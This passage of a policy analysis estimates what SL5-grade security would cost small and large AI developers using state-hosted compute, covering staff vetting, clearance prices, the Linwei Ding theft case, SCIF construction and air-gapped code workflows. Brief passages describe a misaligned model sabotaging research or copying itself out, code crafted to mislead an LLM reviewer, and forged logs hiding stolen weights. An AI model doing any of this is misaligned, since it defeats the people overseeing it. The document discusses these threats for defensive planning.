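The SBA's Office of Advocacy asked for guidance on a more modest arrangement, in which a contractor confines protected information to one part of its network, called an enclave, and has only that part certified. It thought enclaves would work best if large contractors built them for their small suppliers. An enclave reduces both the amount of equipment to protect and n, since people outside it no longer count. Conversely, CSIS points out that when officials label too much information as sensitive, they bring unnecessary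 systems and employees into the area that needs assessment.

### How far the figures apply to AI developers

CMMC's dollar amounts do not carry over to SL5, because CMMC protects unclassified information on business networks, and even Level 3 is a supplement to ordinary cybersecurity that falls far short of SL5. The Level 3 estimates still give a low reference point for R. In its first year, a small contractor would pay about $3.2 million for the Level 3 safeguards and a larger one about $25 million. If these were the two developers' only costs beyond the hosted facility and the $50,000 per person, their burdens would be about 1.8% and 1.1%, so the small developer's disadvantage would be slight. An R of $30 million assumes that the tenant's part of SL5 costs roughly ten times as much as Level 3 costs a small contractor. That is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it.

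As in defence, writing policies, documenting controls and preparing for inspections should cost an AI developer of 300 people nearly as much as one of 4,000. Monitoring laptops and training staff should cost the smaller developer much less. Identifying the tasks that each organisation has to perform once is therefore a better way to estimate R than scaling down a large developer's security budget.

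AI developers also spend a smaller share of their money on people than most contractors do. The small developer in the example has a budget of more than $3 million per employee, because most of its spending is on chips. Vetting and monitoring at $50,000 per employee take up 1.5% of that budget, compared with 20% for a contractor with a budget of $250,000 per employee. A small AI developer may therefore be able to afford a cost per employee that would ruin a small engineering firm.

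In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that an AI developer may lose more from slower research than from direct security costs such as equipment and staff. If fewer employees can reach the weights, some of them find it harder to contribute. If a company divides up information about its models, fewer people look at each research problem. Brundage considers a measure that slowed research by half to be untenable for a company acting alone in a market where no developer is more than a few months ahead.

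A rough calculation supports the emphasis on delay. Suppose security makes both developers' work 10% less productive, and count that as a loss of 10% of their budgets. The large developer loses $2 billion, almost nine times its residual security bill of $230 million. The small one loses $100 million, about twice its bill of $45 million. With the bills included, the total burden is 11.15% of the large developer's budget and 14.5% of the small one's. The small developer's burden as a share of its budget therefore falls from about 3.9 times the large developer's to 1.3 times, but only because both are much worse off. This ratio alone is a poor measure of whether a policy has succeeded.

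The slowdown may also differ between small and large developers. In a firm of 300, one engineer may write training code, prepare data and decide which runs to launch. Rules that separate these roles or require two people to approve an operation could delay work there when someone is on holiday, whereas a firm of 4,000 has substitutes. However, a small team in one office has fewer internal boundaries to cross. The contractor estimates don't measure this difference because they include hours spent on compliance but not the projects that compliance delays.

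Brundage also thinks that developers could share more of the cost. Governments and philanthropists could pay for research on protecting weights and for well-documented software that any developer could adapt, with examples for particular chips and kinds of model. Small developers would benefit most, since each would otherwise have to develop the same tools on a much smaller budget. This would reduce R in the formula without another building, though not to zero. Brundage expects that companies will always need some security software of their own, because their hardware and software differ.

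### One project or several

The total exposure to theft also depends on how many developers the state lets in. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the related question of whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. AGI means AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Forethought describes the piece as a rough note and expresses little confidence in its conclusions.

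The note distinguishes two kinds of opening for an attacker. The first kind grows with the number of projects, because each project has its own security systems that might fail. The second kind, which includes people and buildings, grows with the total size of the effort. In the formula, each additional project adds another R, while v·n depends on the total number of people across all projects. Merging projects removes duplicate systems, but if the merged project grows larger than the separate ones would have been, it could be more exposed than they were.

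A reader questioned this last point, arguing that if total resources stayed constant, a merger should reduce exposure because defenders would have to check one set of software libraries instead of three. One of the note's authors replied with the example of three companies of 100 employees each and a central project of 1,000. The author assumed that a government that merged the companies to beat China would also spend much more money and hire many more people. Each argument works on its own assumptions, but the reader and the author disagree about whether a government would merge the projects without expanding them.

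State-hosted training compute lies between the two options. The tenants share a building, a network boundary and a supply of chips, but each keeps its own code, staff and suppliers. Each additional tenant therefore adds another R and another group of people, but no second H unless it needs a separate building. The host could remove some duplication by requiring all tenants to use the same software libraries, but tenants would then lose some control over their own code, and one flaw in those libraries would affect them all.

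Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would be a net harm, chiefly because it would concentrate power. It thinks several projects could be secure enough, since the US government could provide strong security to all of them or require them to achieve it. Forethought concedes that its authors are not security experts and lists this among the reasons its best guess could be wrong. It adds that a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks. A building that holds several developers' models might also attract such attacks, since a thief who broke through its shared defences might get more than one model.

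A critic rejected the conclusion about security, arguing that several projects could not be nearly as secure as one because their overall security would be that of the weakest. The critic added that more projects with the same capability would mean more people who could leak information or turn out to be spies. The author replied that each project only has to be secure enough for the risks involved, even if a single project would be more secure, and that a single project might not employ fewer people in total. The author expected the US government to be able to provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects, but did not cost this, and the critic gave no figures either.

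The critic's objection is strong when the projects have similar models. Suppose that each of five tenants has a 2% chance of having its model stolen each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one model is stolen is then about 10%. If one careless tenant has a 20% chance instead, this rises to about 26%, most of it due to that tenant. Real thieves would raise the risk further by looking for the careless tenant first. The assumption of independence is also doubtful in a shared building, where a single flaw in the host's network could expose all five tenants at once.

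The objection is much weaker when the models differ greatly in capability, because a thief who steals a small developer's weaker model still lacks the leading developer's best one. The host could then match each tenant's obligations to what its model can do, much as the draft SL5 standard applies only to covered models. But this would not help a small developer with a model close to the frontier, which is the kind of firm that needs SL5 hosting most.

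A host that accepts the weakest-project objection cannot let a developer with 300 staff run a lighter insider-threat programme than one with 4,000, even though Mitch and colleagues would like security rules to take account of a firm's capacity. The Department of Defense refused to exempt small contractors on similar grounds: "The value of information and the impact of its loss does not diminish" when a subcontractor holds it. Small developers would then have to meet the full R from much smaller budgets, unless the state paid part of it. If the state can secure only two to five projects, it may give the places to the largest developers, whose models it has most reason to protect.

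## Vetting and monitoring the developer's own staff

Guards can keep outsiders out of the building, but a researcher who works on the model has a valid badge, and the network accepts that researcher's commands because the developer has approved them. Nevo lists five ways to attack an AI company through people: bribery, extortion, getting a candidate hired, pressuring the whole organisation, and using access that the organisation has knowingly granted. The host can make some of these attacks less rewarding, for example by capping the data that leaves the building, but it doesn't choose the developer's employees or know which of them have money troubles.

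Screening works best against a planted candidate, whose past may contain something to find. An employee who joins honestly and takes a bribe three years later has nothing for screening to find when hired. To catch that person, the developer has to keep monitoring its staff, so it pays the cost per person (v in the formula for security cost) every year.

### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues assign every position in the organisation one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people with custody of the weights. They call the scheme the strongest approximation of government clearance that a private company can feasibly build.

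| Level | Vetting | Duties in the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, rescreening every 18 months | Confidentiality, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | The same |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
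| SenL-5 | Disclosure form, the same interviews, rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire that the US government gives to people who need a security clearance. The SF-86 covers past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and offences. A company can ask the same questions, but it may check the answers only against sources open to a private employer. It must also rescreen anyone who moves to a more sensitive role or whose behaviour sets off an alert. New staff may get provisional access, with extra safeguards, while their vetting continues.

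Monitoring also increases with the level. At the lowest level, the developer runs periodic criminal-record checks and audits accounts, while at SenL-5 it closely watches activity on the most restricted systems. When an operation on the weights needs two people's approval, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues justify the two-person rule partly by the limits of private vetting, since a spy who passed the interviews would still need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

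### Two people in every Red Zone

Every point of access to the SL5 network must be inside a Red Zone, where two authorised people must be present at all times. SenL-5 holders may enter without an escort, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting technicians, needs a SenL-5 holder with them throughout. The developer must log what escorted people do.

Keeping two people in one room day and night takes 336 person-hours a week, or 8.4 people on 40-hour weeks. If each of them loses six weeks a year to holidays, illness and training, the number needed rises to about 9.5. That number doesn't depend on the size of the firm, so even the basic 8.4 people would be 2.8% of a staff of 300 but 0.2% of a staff of 4,000.

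A developer could probably avoid some of this by closing the room at night. The government rules behind Red Zones allow a room to be left unoccupied once staff have locked the material away. A room open ten hours a day, five days a week, needs only 100 person-hours a week, which researchers who would have been at their desks anyway can supply.

Closing the room at night also costs money, because nobody can log in to an isolated network from home. If a training run fails at ten in the evening, the host's technicians may be able to restart it from a saved copy, but a fault in the training code has to wait until someone who understands the code comes in. Suppose the small developer from the earlier example spends $600 million of its $1 billion budget on computing. An idle hour then wastes about $68,000, and a ten-hour outage about $685,000. If each member of the pair costs $400,000 a year, round-the-clock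 cover costs about $3.4 million a year and pays for itself if it prevents five such outages in that time. A small developer would have good reason to keep the room open, even though 0.3% of its budget would go on people who may have little to do at night. The large developer may need several rooms, but it is more likely to have researchers working late in them already.

The escort rule has a larger effect, because anyone who uses the network every day must either hold SenL-5 or work beside someone who does. This undermines the purpose of sorting staff into five levels, which is to limit expensive vetting to a few people. Suppose 200 of the small developer's 300 staff use the network and one SenL-5 holder can escort four colleagues (the draft doesn't specify a ratio). At least 40 holders would then spend their working days escorting, and few of them would get much research done. The developer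 would do better to vet nearly all 200 to the top level.

That creates a problem with the definition of SenL-5, because version 0.1 doesn't separate depth of vetting from a role with custody of the weights. A developer could vet 200 people to SenL-5 depth without giving them access to the weights, but giving all 200 custody would defeat the purpose of having custodians. Under either definition, a budget for v should assume top-level vetting for most technical staff.

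### What a government clearance costs

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most background investigations for the US government and aims to recover their full cost, so its prices are a fair guide to what these investigations cost. DCSA (2025) set the prices that took effect on 1 October 2026. The waiting times in the table are for defence contractors' staff. The careers site ClearanceJobs reported them from a 2026 meeting between DCSA and industry.

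| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, for agencies outside defence | $455 | $5,890 |
| Investigation and decision, for the Department of Defense | $735 | $6,240 |
| Days to start the case | 21 | 20 |
| Days to investigate | 59 | 97 |
| Days to decide | 117 | 126 |
| Total days | 197 | 243 |

At $6,240 each, Top Secret investigations would cost $1.9 million for the small developer's 300 staff and $25 million for the large one's 4,000. These are one-time costs, equal to 0.19% and 0.12% of the developers' yearly budgets. Continuous vetting, in which the government runs automated record checks and follows up any alerts, then costs at most $94.80 per person a year for the standard service. In the example of the two developers, v was $50,000 a year, eight times the price of the investigation. If that figure is roughly right, most of v goes on monitoring, escorts and administration,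 and free background checks would do little to reduce it.

DCSA also prices parts of an investigation separately. It charges $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the employee and $424 for an interview with someone who knows them, so interviewing one employee and four references would cost $2,835. A private firm might charge more or less, but a similar sum is plausible.

DCSA charges $24 to check the FBI's investigation files, $11 for the defence department's index of investigations and $10 for the Treasury's financial-crime records, plus a processing fee. A private employer ordinarily can't buy access to any of these. State vetting is therefore useful mainly because its investigators can see such records, and much less because it is subsidised.

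Delay is harder to compare because the totals in the table are averages over all cases, whereas older official figures covered only the fastest 90%. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gave 57 days for Top Secret in early 2026, but that figure uses the older basis and covers only the investigation. Congress's auditor, GAO, has also found errors in agencies' figures for 2024, and time at the start of the process that nobody measured. The average of 243 days is more useful to a developer waiting for an engineer, although it may be too low.

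### Who is eligible

A developer could not order a $6,240 investigation itself, because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) takes orders from federal agencies, under agreements with them. The government normally pays for the clearances of contractors' staff, and the employer pays their salaries while they wait.

According to RAND, a person can get a security clearance only if they need classified information for official duties, a federal agency sponsors them, and the agency finds them eligible after an investigation. Even then, they may see only the particular information they need. A private developer's weights and training code are trade secrets, and their value doesn't make them classified. Unless the developer also has a classified contract, its researchers have no official need for classified information, so an agency has no basis for sponsoring them.

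The government's vetting for people who don't need a clearance fits better. ClearanceJobs' *customer experience takes central stage in security clearance reform* (2026) notes that many federal employees and contractors handle sensitive systems or citizens' data without holding a clearance. The government now reports on their vetting by the risk of the position, and the article gives waits of 109 days for moderate risk and 220 for high risk. If the state counted tenants' researchers as people working in a sensitive federal facility, it could perhaps vet them this way without classifying their work. An agency would still have to order and pay for the investigations, and the host could take on that role.

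Citizenship is a harder obstacle, because only US citizens can hold a clearance, apart from rare limited authorisations for foreigners with skills the government can't find elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-citizens and foreign offices among their unsolved problems. Investigators find it harder to check the background of someone who has lived abroad, and a foreign government may be able to threaten an employee's relatives in their home country.

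American AI developers employ many foreign researchers, so excluding them would be expensive. Suppose 40% of the staff at both developers are foreign nationals, and replacing each one costs $300,000 in recruiters' fees, higher pay and lost work. The small developer would spend $36 million to replace 120 people, or 3.6% of its annual budget, and the large one would spend $480 million to replace 1,600, or 2.4%. The small developer's bill would be more than twice the $15 million it spends on vetting each year. Each additional ten percentage points of foreign staff would add 0.9% of the annual budget at the small developer and 0.6% at the large one.

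These figures probably understate the difference between the two firms. The large developer can move some people to products that don't involve protected models, while the small one may have no such work. If all tenants had to recruit citizens at the same time, pay would rise, and the richest could outbid the others. Some skills might not be available at all.

The government can admit foreigners to sensitive places without giving them a clearance. DCSA sells a $74 screening for people with foreign ties who need access to defence systems or facilities, and a $96 check on foreign military students, with a $79 follow-up after 90 days. Both fall far short of what SL5 would require, but a host could add deeper interviews, narrower access and closer monitoring, and accept that some risk would remain.

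### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, is the best-documented recent insider in AI. He worked on software for the company's supercomputing data centres and became a permanent US resident in 2021. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The first indictment cited more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one system. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded them to his own computer.

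While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company, Rongshu, and in 2023 founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he had not told Google about either company. They also alleged that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge several times to make it look as if he was at the office.

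In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the thefts, that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* also reports a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five sanctioned organisations. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over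 US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

Vetting Ding when Google hired him in 2019 would probably not have stopped him, because the Chinese business ties that prosecutors described began around June 2022. Rescreening every 13 months might also have missed the thefts, since the uploads lasted less than a year and could have fallen between two checks. But a later check might have turned up Zhisuan in company records before Ding left with the files.

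The reporting duties at SenL-3 would have covered his foreign contacts and second job, but they depend on the employee telling the truth. They are still useful because an employer that discovers an unreported company has grounds to suspend access immediately, without proving theft.

Technical barriers would have done more. He could not have sent files to a personal cloud account from a network with no outside connection. A double-door entrance with a second identity check would have made a borrowed badge much less useful, and the rule that two people must be present would have given someone a chance to notice that the person using the badge was not its owner. A state host supplies most of these barriers, but only for work the tenant does on the isolated network.

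A citizens-only rule would have excluded Ding too, but one conviction can't show whether foreign staff in general pose enough additional risk to justify losing them. The sentence also seems unlikely to deter many people, even though Chhabria went above the standard range of zero to six months. Someone might risk a year in prison if a foreign investor offered him his own company.

State vetting would be better than Google's, but it also fails sometimes. A footnote in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists people who abused access to classified information, including Robert Hanssen at the FBI, Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency and two contractors, Edward Snowden and Harold Martin. Some insiders escaped detection for decades. These cases show that a clearance can't replace monitoring, but they can't be used to estimate how often vetting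 fails, because the list leaves out the very large number of people who held clearances and betrayed nothing.

The same footnote includes a case closer to a small developer's situation. Terry Childs, the main network engineer for San Francisco's technology department, had administrative control of the city's fibre-optic network and denied others control over parts of it. He could do this without a foreign backer because the system depended on one person. A firm with 300 staff is more likely than one with 4,000 to depend on a single engineer in this way, and the remedy is to train a second person, whoever does the vetting.

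### The insider-threat programme

A developer needs to combine what it learns about its staff. Thiergart and colleagues want the insider-threat programme to coordinate information security, personnel security, lawyers, human resources and physical security, and to be able to suspend access as soon as warning signs appear. The government's catalogue gives particular weight to personnel records, because some insider crimes follow long-running grievances or conflicts with colleagues, which login records would not reveal.

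Vetting and monitoring staff is hard to do well in a small firm. One lawyer and two people in human resources may have to judge a colleague they eat lunch with, and the person under suspicion may be a founder. Staff may also hesitate to report a friend when everyone will guess who made the report. But in a firm of 300 people, somebody will probably notice that a colleague has stopped coming to the office, which thousands of people at Google could easily miss. A small firm mainly lacks independent investigators, and it could pay an outside firm to supply them.

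Defence contractors keep these duties even though the government vets their staff. Federal rules require each company with access to classified information to appoint a facility security officer and a senior official for insider threats, and to report worrying facts about its cleared employees. According to ClearanceJobs, the security officer matters to continuous vetting because the officer knows whether an employee still works at the company, has the employee's current contact details and can tell how urgent a case is. At the meeting with DCSA, industry representatives complained that the government sometimes contacted employees about an alert before involving the security officer.

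Developers may also have to monitor their AI models. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out, but they leave specific measures to later versions. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the government should test and continuously monitor models it gives sensitive access, much as it does with people. A tenant that lets models write and run research code would have to do the same. Interviews and disclosure forms are of no use for models, and the monitoring work grows with the amount the models do. A firm with few employees and many AI agents would therefore have more to monitor than its headcount suggests.

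### If the state vetted tenants' staff

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5 and name three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal powers. A state host could easily use classified contracts, because it will already have a contract with every tenant. Nevo's proposal, in which federal agencies would design the screening, would leave more of the work to the companies.

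Vetting capacity should not be the main difficulty. DCSA had about 100,700 open cases in early 2026, so vetting all 4,300 employees of the two example developers at once would add only about 4%.

Delays in vetting would cost developers far more than the investigation fees. Suppose new recruits make up a fifth of each developer's staff every year, and each waits 243 days to enter a Red Zone, doing no work in the meantime. The small developer would lose 40 person-years of work a year and the large one about 530. At $500,000 per person-year, that is $20 million for the small developer, or 2% of its budget, and $266 million for the large one, or 1.3%. Investigating the small developer's 60 recruits would cost only about $370,000. If recruits could do half their normal work outside the Red Zone, these losses would halve.

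Paying for a faster investigation would help only a little. DCSA's priority service costs 8% more, but the investigation is only 40% of the average wait for a Top Secret clearance, and the decision afterwards takes longer. Letting recruits start early is more promising. DCSA already provides free automated record checks that let an agency accept the risk of a new employee starting before the full investigation ends. Combined with the draft's provisional access, a similar check might let a tenant's recruits begin less sensitive work within weeks. The host would then have to decide how much risk to accept on behalf of its other tenants.

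Some candidates would fail vetting. If one in twenty did, the small developer would lose 15 of its existing staff and the large one 200. The small developer would be more likely to lose the only person who knew how to do a particular task. The state would gain a veto over whom a private company employs in its most important jobs, possibly including its founder. Tenants would want written criteria, a right of appeal and a time limit on decisions, none of which is easy to provide when the reasons for refusal are secret.

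After a favourable decision, the state's continuous checks cover events that leave an official record, such as an arrest. They don't show whether a researcher has started opening files unrelated to their project. The checks have also created a new source of delay for the roughly 984,000 industry employees already enrolled. According to ClearanceJobs, an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract, and companies have no reliable timetable for resolving one.

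The host could also analyse activity logs for all tenants together. A central team might notice that the same recruiter had approached people at three tenants, and it would give small firms the independent investigators they lack. Nevo suggests two related services, which are a clear way for staff to tell the government about threats and suspicious approaches, and mock attacks in which government testers use real insider credentials to see whether anyone notices. Small developers would gain more from these services than from free background checks, because the services would reduce R, the fixed cost that stays with each developer. But a joint team would need access to personnel files and to records of what researchers do all day, from which the state would learn a good deal about the research.

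Employment law limits how far developers can vet and monitor their staff. Thiergart and colleagues question whether sufficient monitoring is feasible in California, which has laws on employees' personal data and background reports, and in Illinois, which restricts the use of fingerprints and other biometric data. The draft itself gives San Francisco as an example of a city with a remote research office. Congress could override such state laws for designated positions. Otherwise, each tenant would need its own legal advice for every state where its staff work, and a small developer might find it cheaper to move everyone with access to a single office.

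## Research offices, workstations and the route for code

Putting everyone with access into one office would save legal fees, but the office would then need much of the data centre's protection. Its staff write the code that trains the model, and the host's chips run whatever code the developer has approved.

### From a desk to the chips

Suppose an engineer at a small developer wants to speed up one step of a training run. The change is 200 lines of code and relies on an open-source package, which is software published for anyone to use.

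The engineer writes the change at a workstation on the SL5 network, which extends from the data centre into the office. An attacker who controls the workstation can read the developer's training code or add lines to it in the engineer's name. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, points out that an important secret can be just a couple of lines of code, and that stealing it also helps an attacker plan sabotage. The cap on data leaving the weight enclave doesn't protect the code, because the code is tiny and outside the enclave. The developer has to secure its own workstations, though the host could supply a standard machine with every unnecessary function removed.

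Packages cause more trouble because build tools, which assemble a program from its parts, normally download them from the internet. *An Evaluation of Air-gapped Software Builds*, a student thesis project, explains that carrying packages into an air-gapped network (one with no outside connection) on a USB stick leaves developers with different versions of the same package, and test machines that no longer match the ones used for real work. The tenant therefore needs an internal library of approved packages, filled through the host's staging area for outside data. Approval matters because an attacker who slips hostile code into a popular package can reach every developer who uses it. The host could run the library, but the tenant has to choose the packages and know which others they depend on.

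A colleague then reviews the change. If the reviewer misses a hostile line or deliberately lets it through, that line has the developer's approval. When a language model does part of the review, the code may contain text designed to mislead the model, a risk that Thiergart and colleagues mention in the draft SL5 standard. The tenant has to do the review, because a reviewer from the host would first have to learn how the tenant's software works.

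The tests run outside the weight enclave, on a small model. The tenant writes the tests, and the host secures the test machines because an attacker who controls them can make a bad change pass. These machines need the same kind of chip as the enclave to catch faults that depend on the hardware. If the change passes, a signing system adds a cryptographic signature that the enclave's chips check before running any code. Anyone who steals the signing key can approve their own code, so the key is more useful to an attacker than any single workstation. The host guards the key, and the tenant decides what gets signed.

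The signed program then travels to the data centre. The draft requires at least two encryptors in series on each link between facilities. They must come from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic, and each must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption hardware. Someone who tapped the line and defeated the encryptors could read the code, but couldn't alter it unnoticed without the signing key. The host and the tenant each secure their own end. An encryptor that fails blocks all traffic, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to provide backups, so a broken device could cut an office off from its training run.

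Traffic from the weight enclave that leaves a Red Zone must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit. Taken literally, the specification would require such conduit along the whole cable to San Francisco, but the draft's overview mentions it only for nearby connections.

Once the chips have checked the signature, the code runs with direct access to the weights. A hostile change that passes this check could ruin the training run, plant a hidden flaw in the model or try to leak the weights. The host can stop the chips from running unsigned code, but only the tenant can judge whether the model is learning as it should.

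The engineer receives logs with error messages, speed measurements and a curve showing how the model's errors are falling. An attacker could hide fragments of the weights in these logs, or forge them so that sabotage looks like normal progress. The host monitors the volume and pattern of this traffic, and the tenant decides what the logs contain.

### Debugging without a live session

Researchers often work interactively, typing a line of code and looking at the result before deciding what to type next. Thiergart and colleagues ban this inside weight enclaves because an open session would let someone run untested commands beside the weights.

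The rules are looser on the rest of the SL5 network. Researchers there can try out code that has not had a full human review, and less capable models don't have to be in the enclave. Most everyday experiments can therefore run at close to normal speed, although without internet access.

The ban matters most for faults that appear only at full scale, such as an error that occurs when thousands of chips exchange data. Suppose an engineer needs five attempts to find such a fault. At ten minutes per attempt in a live session, the search takes 50 minutes. If each attempt takes two hours because it has to go through review, testing and signing, the search takes ten hours. For the small developer in the earlier example, whose chips cost about $68,000 an hour, the cost of idle chips rises from about $57,000 to $685,000. Ten such faults a year would add about $6.3 million, or 0.6% of the developer's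 budget.

A large developer that spent the same proportion of its budget on chips would lose the same share if they all stood idle, but it is more likely to have other work for them. Both could reduce the loss by having diagnostic tools approved and signed in advance, and by restarting the run without the faulty change while they look for the cause.

### What a Red Zone asks of an office

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that keeps people outside from overhearing conversations. The draft bans windows unless safety codes require them, and any required windows can't open and must be shielded against radio and optical spying. The office needs the same kind of radio shielding and power conditioning as the data centre. Every device must be wired, with its wireless parts removed or disabled. Staff leave their phones outside and can't make video calls from their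 desks.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much of this each office needs. They would apply only a subset of the government's SCIF rules, chosen according to whether the developer mainly fears the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithms. A developer worried only about weights might write much of its code in an ordinary office and send it into the facility as outside data. It would then need a smaller Red Zone, used by the people who run the training and read the logs. But a foreign intelligence service could copy or alter the training code in the ordinary office, and the host would have to screen every code change sent in.

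### What the rooms cost

Published prices for SCIFs in the United States vary by a factor of about three. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* gives an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), from the accounting and advisory firm Plante Moran, puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says that smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, from the property news site Bisnow, reports that construction frequently costs more than $500 per square foot.

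Small SCIFs cost more per square foot because part of the bill is the same for any size. Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a builder, lists the soundproof front door, the access and alarm systems, design, and construction oversight among these fixed costs. Adamo Security, another builder, says in *The top factors and applications that increase the price* that cutting a 600-square-foot SCIF to 300 square feet does not halve its price. Both firms sell SCIFs but have no obvious reason to exaggerate this effect.

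The prices give a rough split between the fixed cost per site and the cost per seat. If each extra square foot costs $500 and a 3,000-square-foot SCIF costs $3 million ($1,000 per square foot), the floor area accounts for $1.5 million and the fixed cost is the remaining $1.5 million.

The space per person is also uncertain. *Scaling up the software development process* (2017), a case study of a scientific software project, reports that members of one team thought they had about 43 square feet each. The table below assumes 150 square feet per person, to allow for corridors, meeting rooms and entrances. It also assumes that each site needs five guards, enough to staff one post day and night, and two security managers, and that these seven people cost an average of $150,000 a year each.

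| | 50 researchers | 200 researchers | 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (square feet) | 7,500 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Construction that grows with seats | $3.75 million | $15 million | $75 million |
| Fixed construction cost per site | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Total construction | $5.25 million | $16.5 million | $76.5 million |
| Construction per seat | $105,000 | $82,500 | $76,500 |
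| Guards and managers per seat, each year | $21,000 | $5,250 | $1,050 |

The totals leave out rent, computers and network encryptors. Applying the published range of $350 to $1,000 to the whole floor area gives $2.6 million to $7.5 million for 50 researchers and $52.5 million to $150 million for 1,000. A large developer with several offices would pay the fixed cost at each one, and a very large site would probably need more than one guard post.

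The middle column fits the small developer from the earlier example, where 200 of the 300 staff use the network. Its construction bill of $16.5 million is 1.65% of one year's budget. If the large developer also needs seats for two-thirds of its 4,000 staff, it pays about $200 million, or 1% of one year's budget. Both could spread this over ten years or more, so construction is a minor expense for either. A new firm with 50 researchers and a first-year budget of $100 million would find construction much harder to afford, since the room alone would take more than 5% of that budget.

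Changes to the SCIF rules could push the prices up. Area Development reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets the rules, has been revising them for the first time since 2010 and is expected to require more radio shielding. Bisnow says many existing rooms will need expensive work, such as adding foils that block radio signals. The rules on who can build a SCIF could also raise prices. According to Plante Moran, all the workers must be US citizens, and some need clearances.

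The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) instead starts with the local price of an ordinary office, then adds separate factors for security features and for security labour during construction. A developer in San Francisco would therefore start from a higher base than the national averages.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Plante Moran estimates that accreditation takes 6 to 18 months, on top of planning and construction, and includes design reviews, inspections and tests for leaking sound and signals. The whole process can take several years. Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* warns that soundproof doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive. Paperwork starts well before construction, with forms such as ODNI's 20-page *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist*, which the accrediting official uses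 to set a room's minimum requirements.

The draft SL5 standard allows self-accreditation, which could shorten the wait. But a state host may insist on government accreditation for any outside office that connects to its network. A large developer can keep working in its existing secure rooms while it waits for a new one, whereas a new entrant has to wait before its first hosted run.

### How much isolation slows the work

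Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much an air gap slows research on training AI models. Woepse and Wong come closest in *Software development challenges with air-gap isolation* (2018), for which they surveyed staff at Analytical Graphics, a commercial software company that dealt with air gaps daily. The survey was a first step towards quantifying the effect on developers' productivity. They noted that earlier research on the trade-off between security and performance had mostly studied software users and overlooked developers. A survey can identify what frustrates developers without showing how much more they would have produced on a connected network, and a company that makes conventional software is only a rough guide to AI research.

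Without such measurements, the cost has to be estimated by adding up the extra work that isolation creates. Researchers need a second computer outside the Red Zone to use the internet, and someone has to maintain copies of manuals and reference sites inside the zone. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to chief information security officers, recommends preparing early by recording, with employees' consent, which websites they use, and then finding a replacement for each. Wikipedia, for example, can be downloaded. The post also suggests trying new security tools while staff can still use their old ones, so that they can complain about delays before the new tools become compulsory.

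Some replacements depend on other companies. For example, a coding assistant that runs on its supplier's computers will not work in a Red Zone unless the supplier agrees to install it there. A developer can use its own model instead, but this is a bigger sacrifice if its model is worse than the best ones on sale.

Much of this work is a fixed cost. If ten engineers at $400,000 a year keep the duplicate systems running, they cost $4 million, or 0.4% of the small developer's budget and 0.02% of the large one's. Much of the cost of vetting packages is also fixed. If a developer relies on 500 packages, each gets six updates a year, and checking an update takes ten hours, the vetting takes 30,000 hours, or about 17 person-years, and costs $6.7 million. Together the two items cost $10.7 million, more than a third of the $30 million assumed in the example for R, the fixed cost that stays with the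 developer.

A host could take over much of this work by vetting packages for everyone. If five tenants split the cost of vetting the same 500 packages, each would pay about $1.3 million. Thompson (2024) argues in *Hardening Open Source Software for Secure Environments*, a presentation from the US foreign aid agency USAID, that people in secure environments should get the popular packages they already use elsewhere. If each tenant wrote its own replacements instead, it would need even more engineers, and the software would have fewer users to find its flaws.

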